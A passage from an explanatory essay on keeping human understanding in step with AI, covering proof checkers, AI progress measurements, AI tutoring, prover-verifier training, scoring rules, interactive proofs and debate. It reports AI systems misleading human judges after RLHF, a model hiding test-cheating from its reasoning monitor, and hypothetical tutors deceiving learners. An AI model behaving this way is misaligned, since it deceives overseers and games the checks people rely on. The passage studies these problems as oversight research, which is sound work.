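Mathematicians had no deadline for understanding the Riemann proof. If a decision on 21 November had depended on its reasoning, the proof would have been above the learnability ceiling, even though people could learn parts of it two weeks later. Almost everyone taking an exam that day would have been guessing, including Alpöge on some topics, although the proof was correct.

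### Subjects without a proof checker

In mathematics, people who cannot understand a proof can still know its conclusion is true. The same approach works in parts of some other subjects. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) suggests formally verifying that a smart contract limits a party's liability, or that a set of security policies achieves its purpose under certain assumptions. Lean's own organisation lists new libraries for economic theory and statistics.

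In all these cases, the checker can confirm what follows from the assumptions but not whether the assumptions are true of the world. A theorem about markets may hold whenever buyers are fully informed, but an economist still has to find out whether the buyers in a real market are. In the lake example, Lean could confirm that water will back up north of the mill if the survey and the flow equations are right, but not that the sandbar exists or that the equations account for the factory that draws water from the lake.

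If the AI's full account were beyond what the councillor could learn, she would therefore neither understand it nor have a proof that it was true. A formal statement about the lake would also be harder to get right than one about prime numbers. To express "the lake will not reach the road" in Lean, someone would have to decide where the road begins, how high it is and which storms to include. If they left out early spring storms, the road could flood in April even though the proof was correct.

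## Proposals for keeping human understanding in step with AI

Most subjects have no proof checker, so people who want to test an AI's account still have to learn some of it. AI is improving much faster than people learn. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year. In early December, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

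Nothing in the measurements of human learning suggests a comparable change. If people cannot speed up much, better methods could still help them learn more per hour. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount people need to learn doubles as fast as the length of AI's tasks. A method that multiplies their learning per hour by *k* then keeps them level for

3.6 × log₂ *k* months

Tripling the rate at which people learn lets them keep up with AI for less than six months, and a tenfold increase lets them keep up for a year. After that, they fall behind again unless they find another improvement.

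### What task lengths and problem counts leave out

Neither figure measures the amount to learn, which may grow more slowly or faster than this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines METR's time horizon as how long people typically need for tasks that an AI completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. Because the scale is based on how long skilled people take, it mostly describes work that people can already do and provides little information about concepts that nobody has.

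A long task can also contain little to learn. Someone could spend 27 hours moving a company's records into a new format without learning anything that would help with an unseen question. Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem is only five pages long, but few people could learn it in a day.

The horizons are uncertain. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation, but that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

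AI also handles shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons estimated from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long. But performance on real work is rising quickly too. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' success rate on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October.

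Counting solved problems has a different weakness, because a half-page proof counts the same as one with 17 million lines of code. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's October release of results on 372 open problems. OpenAI said it had fully solved 63 per cent of the problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. If a specialist needed 20 hours to learn each result, all 372 would take nearly four years of full-time study. But several of the results may rest on the same idea, just as 250 rules could replace 1,000 facts about the lake.

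A large count of AI solutions can include many that few people need to learn. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website where volunteers have their AI agents work on open problems. Many of the 2,616 reported solutions concerned entries in an encyclopedia of number sequences, and some were valid proofs of misstated problems.

### Teaching fitted to the learner

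Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models teach people through conversation. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how AI systems work, usually inspect a network, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero. In agentic interpretability, the model takes an active part by tracking what the learner knows and misunderstands, offering explanations without being asked, and changing them as the conversation goes on. The learner in turn gets better at predicting the model.

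The proposal draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that people learn most from tasks slightly too hard to do alone but manageable with guidance. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It would detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, set puzzles at that level, and answer questions while introducing an idea that no human player has. The grandmasters in the real experiment had to infer each idea from about four positions, without a description.

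Kim and colleagues would test the learner by asking her to predict how the machine classifies new cases. This is close to Armstrong's exam with *P'* as the answer key. If nobody can obtain the machine's classification, they would instead measure whether she improves at a task the concept should help with, such as winning chess games.

Their examples are all hypothetical, and they report no experiment. In the Harvard trial, students learned nearly three times as much per minute from an AI tutor as in class, which suggests how large the gain might be. By the formula above, a gain of that size is worth less than six months. The trial also taught physics that its teachers already knew, whereas the language models' explanations of how to find faults in circuits brought no measurable gain over practice.

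Such teaching would be hard for researchers to evaluate because no two learners have the same conversation, so trials are hard to repeat or compare. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-in learners for quick, cheap tests, and people for the final ones. But a model might understand a lesson that people would not, as Gemini did when it treated "lack" as a request for brevity.

A model may also be unable to explain its own reasoning accurately. Kim and colleagues compare it to a native speaker who produces fluent sentences but cannot explain the grammar. Such a model could teach a false account of its reasoning without any intent to deceive. The learner's predictions of the model's behaviour would reveal the error only in cases where the behaviour differs from what the account implies.

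Kim and colleagues recommend their approach for cooperative models. They think direct inspection is better suited to high-stakes checks, because a deceptive model can leave things out of a conversation. They also suggest that researchers could alter parts of a network while questioning the model about the effects. A lying model would then have to keep its story consistent with changes the researchers could see.

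A dishonest teacher can also use a detailed picture of the learner to see which falsehoods the learner is unlikely to notice. Armstrong's proposal to reward the tutor for the learner's correct answers could make the tutor more cooperative, but only on material the learner had time to learn.

### Dividing the subject among many people

A town could also divide the learning among several people. By the earlier estimate, a typical student needs 121 hours of practice to master 1,000 separate facts about the lake. Twelve councillors could each learn a twelfth of them in about ten hours. By the formula, this gains the town nearly 13 months, after which the number of people would have to grow tenfold every year to keep up.

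The twelve exams would cover every fact but few of the connections between facts. If a question depends on two facts chosen at random, the chance that the same councillor has learned both is only 8 per cent. For three facts, it is below 1 per cent.

Useful connections between published findings can go unnoticed, as in a medical case King describes. In 1986, Don Swanson, a researcher who studied scientific literature, connected two bodies of work that no publication had linked. One included evidence that fish oil makes blood less viscous. The other included evidence that people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers and toes lose circulation in the cold, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Together these suggested that fish oil might help people with the syndrome.

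Suppose an AI taught one doctor about fish oil and another about Raynaud's, then examined each on their own subject. Both could get full marks without learning that fish oil might treat Raynaud's, so the AI would gain nothing by mentioning the connection. It could even tell the first doctor that fish oil was useless for Raynaud's patients, and she would not know enough about their blood to object.

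If someone thought to ask about fish oil and Raynaud's, and the designers let the two doctors confer, the doctors would probably find the link quickly, since both know about viscosity. But someone has to think of the question first. Examining twelve councillors in every possible pair would take 66 sessions, and examining them in every possible group of five would take 792. The designers could concentrate on the combinations that seem most likely to matter, but the AI may be the only one that can tell which ones do.

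Dividing the AI's account also causes a problem when the council votes, because each councillor can vouch for only a twelfth of it and has to trust colleagues for the rest. If the case for keeping the gate shut depends on eight of the parts, no councillor can judge the whole case, even though all twelve councillors have passed their exams.

### Training AI to write work that people can follow

Developers could train AI to produce clearer work instead of changing the learner. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A large language model, the prover, solved school mathematics problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged whether each solution was correct. In some rounds the prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In others it was "sneaky" and was rewarded for wrong solutions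 that the verifier accepted. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution, which made it harder to fool.

As training went on, people with little time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. But the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as one trained purely to get the right answer, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax. These models are now far out of date, so the size of the loss is mainly of historical interest. Newer models may still lose accuracy for the same reason, since requiring solutions that a weaker reader can follow rules out some methods that work.

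Judging a solution is also easier than learning from it. The people in the experiment decided whether an answer was right, but the researchers did not test whether they could then solve a new problem, which is the result that matters for a comprehension test.

Later experiments found that training a model to satisfy a judge can produce work that only looks sound. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models with rewards based on human approval. People then approved of more answers, but no more of the answers were correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems. Kirchner and colleagues had tried to prevent this by training the verifier against a sneaky opponent.

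A similar problem arises with the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tests. After enough training, the model often kept cheating but stopped writing about it, so its reasoning looked better but was less informative.

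Developers can avoid some of these problems by separating discovery from explanation. One AI finds an answer by any method, and then people or another AI rewrite the result. This shortened the Riemann proof by 99.6 per cent with no loss of accuracy. By the formula, a reduction of that size gains 28 months, much more than a tutor or twelve councillors would. However, people can remove clutter only once, and each line of the shorter proof may still take great effort to read.

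Nothing would confirm that the rewritten account matched the reasoning behind the AI's forecast for the lake. The rewriter might reach the same conclusion through a clear argument that the forecast did not rely on, as seems to have happened between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its code. An exam could still test whether the clear argument led to right answers, but it could not establish that the AI had followed that argument.

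### Exams on the consequences people care about

A town wants to know a fairly short list of things about its lake, such as whether the water will be safe and whether the road will flood. That list need not grow as AI learns more. If the exam covered only such consequences, the councillor would not have to keep up with everything the AI knew. This extends Armstrong's idea of important facts, facts that would change a person's view of a plan.

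A short list of questions gives less protection against rote learning, but this matters less than it seems. If the AI makes the councillor memorise the nights when the road will flood, and the dates are right, she has what she wanted. But she can't adapt if the council decides to open the gate halfway. The designers could add questions about other plans, though each one lengthens the list and may mean she has to learn the reasons after all.

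Rare disasters, such as the lake reaching the road on three nights in April, are a harder problem. If the exam asks about each night of the year, a councillor who expects no floods is right 99.2 per cent of the time. The AI might instead honestly teach her that six April nights each have an even chance of flooding, and three of them do flood. She guesses on those six, gets three right on average, and again scores 99.2 per cent. An AI rewarded for her score therefore gets the same reward for dangerously misleading her that no floods will come as for giving her a useful warning.

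Armstrong's design would exclude these questions, because the prior *P* has to put each one near even odds. The consequences people care about most seldom have such odds. For example, before hearing a plan, people would put their chance of being alive next year well above 50 per cent.

A different scoring rule deals with both difficulties. The councillor could give a probability for each night, and the AI could earn

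log₂(*q* / *p*)

where *q* is the probability she gave to what actually happened and *p* is the probability that *P* gave to it. An answer copied from *P* earns zero, so the translating AI gains nothing by passing on its own estimate, and the questions no longer need even odds.

Suppose *P* gives a 1 per cent chance of flooding every night. The councillor who is sure the road will stay dry says 0.1 per cent throughout. She gains a little on each dry night and loses heavily on the three wet ones, for a total of about −5.2 over the year. The councillor with the warning says 50 per cent on the six April nights and 0.1 per cent on the others, for a total of about +18.7. Yes-or-no marking could not separate the two lessons, but this rule gives the honest one a clearly higher score.

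The rule works only if people can turn what they have learned into sensible probabilities, which takes practice. It also depends on somebody writing a list of consequences, and the AI has no reason to mention a harm that the list omits, such as the slow loss of a fishery.

### Why verification can outrun understanding

Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. Most people would have to try one divisor after another to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but they can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with a single multiplication. A person or a program can also check a very long argument one step at a time, without holding all of it in memory at once.

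A formal check is useful when few people understand a proof. In *The Strange, Dark Tale*, Singal describes a critic who drew a lot of attention online by announcing a potentially fatal flaw in the Riemann proof on the day of its release. Hardly anyone could have answered her by explaining the proof, but mathematicians could point to the Lean check.

Interactive proofs go further, because the verifier does not have to read a proof at all. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced them in 1985. A powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier, which can ask unpredictable questions. An honest prover almost always succeeds if the claim is true, and any prover, however powerful, almost certainly fails if it is false.

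Suppose the AI claims that water from the two sides of the sandbar differs, and the councillor cannot tell the samples apart. She tosses a coin out of the AI's sight to choose between the north and south bottles, pours a glass from the chosen one, and asks the AI which it was. If the two waters were identical, the AI could only guess, and its chance of being right in all *n* rounds would be 1/2ⁿ, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds. If the AI is right all 20 times, she can be confident that the samples differ, although she could not have shown it herself.

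Her confidence also comes without any further knowledge. Each time the AI answers "north" or "south", it tells her something she already knew from the coin. She could have written out the entire record of the test alone. This is the idea behind a zero-knowledge proof, in which the verifier learns that the claim is true and nothing else. (In this simple version she has to keep to the rules. If she poured from a third, unlabelled bottle, she might learn which sample it matched. Stronger protocols prevent that.)

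Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs work for any question a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe. One such question is whether White can force a win in a chess-like game with a limited number of moves. With standard cryptography, the proof can also be zero-knowledge, so a player could become practically certain that White can force a win without learning a single good move.

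These guarantees rest on several assumptions. The verifier's random choices must be hidden from the prover, and the verifier, or the program doing the verifying, must follow the procedure correctly. The prover must be able to do the computation, which for Shamir's hardest cases may be beyond any real machine. Most importantly, the claim must be exact. If the north bottle had stood in the sun, the AI could pass the councillor's test by noticing the temperature, and she might wrongly conclude that the sandbar had changed the water. With a forecast, the AI could prove that its model predicts a dry road, but it could not prove that the model is right about the lake.

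Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) adapted the idea to less exact questions in *AI safety via debate*. Two AIs argue for opposite answers and narrow their disagreement to a single point that a person can judge. The method assumes that the person judges that point correctly and that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. The judge may learn very little about the subject beyond that point.

Interactive proofs and Armstrong's exam both depend on a question that the AI cannot foresee. The person answers it in the exam, so a correct answer is evidence of what she has learned, whereas the AI answers it in an interactive proof and her abilities need not change. If the councillor received a zero-knowledge proof about the two bottles and then sat the exam on the lake's depth, she would still score about 50 per cent.

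Such proofs therefore replace the exam instead of extending it. Because they don't require the person to learn the subject, they can give assurance above the learnability ceiling but don't raise it. They also cover only the claims somebody asks the AI to prove, so a sound proof that the AI's model predicts an end to cancer would not reveal that the model also predicts everyone's death.
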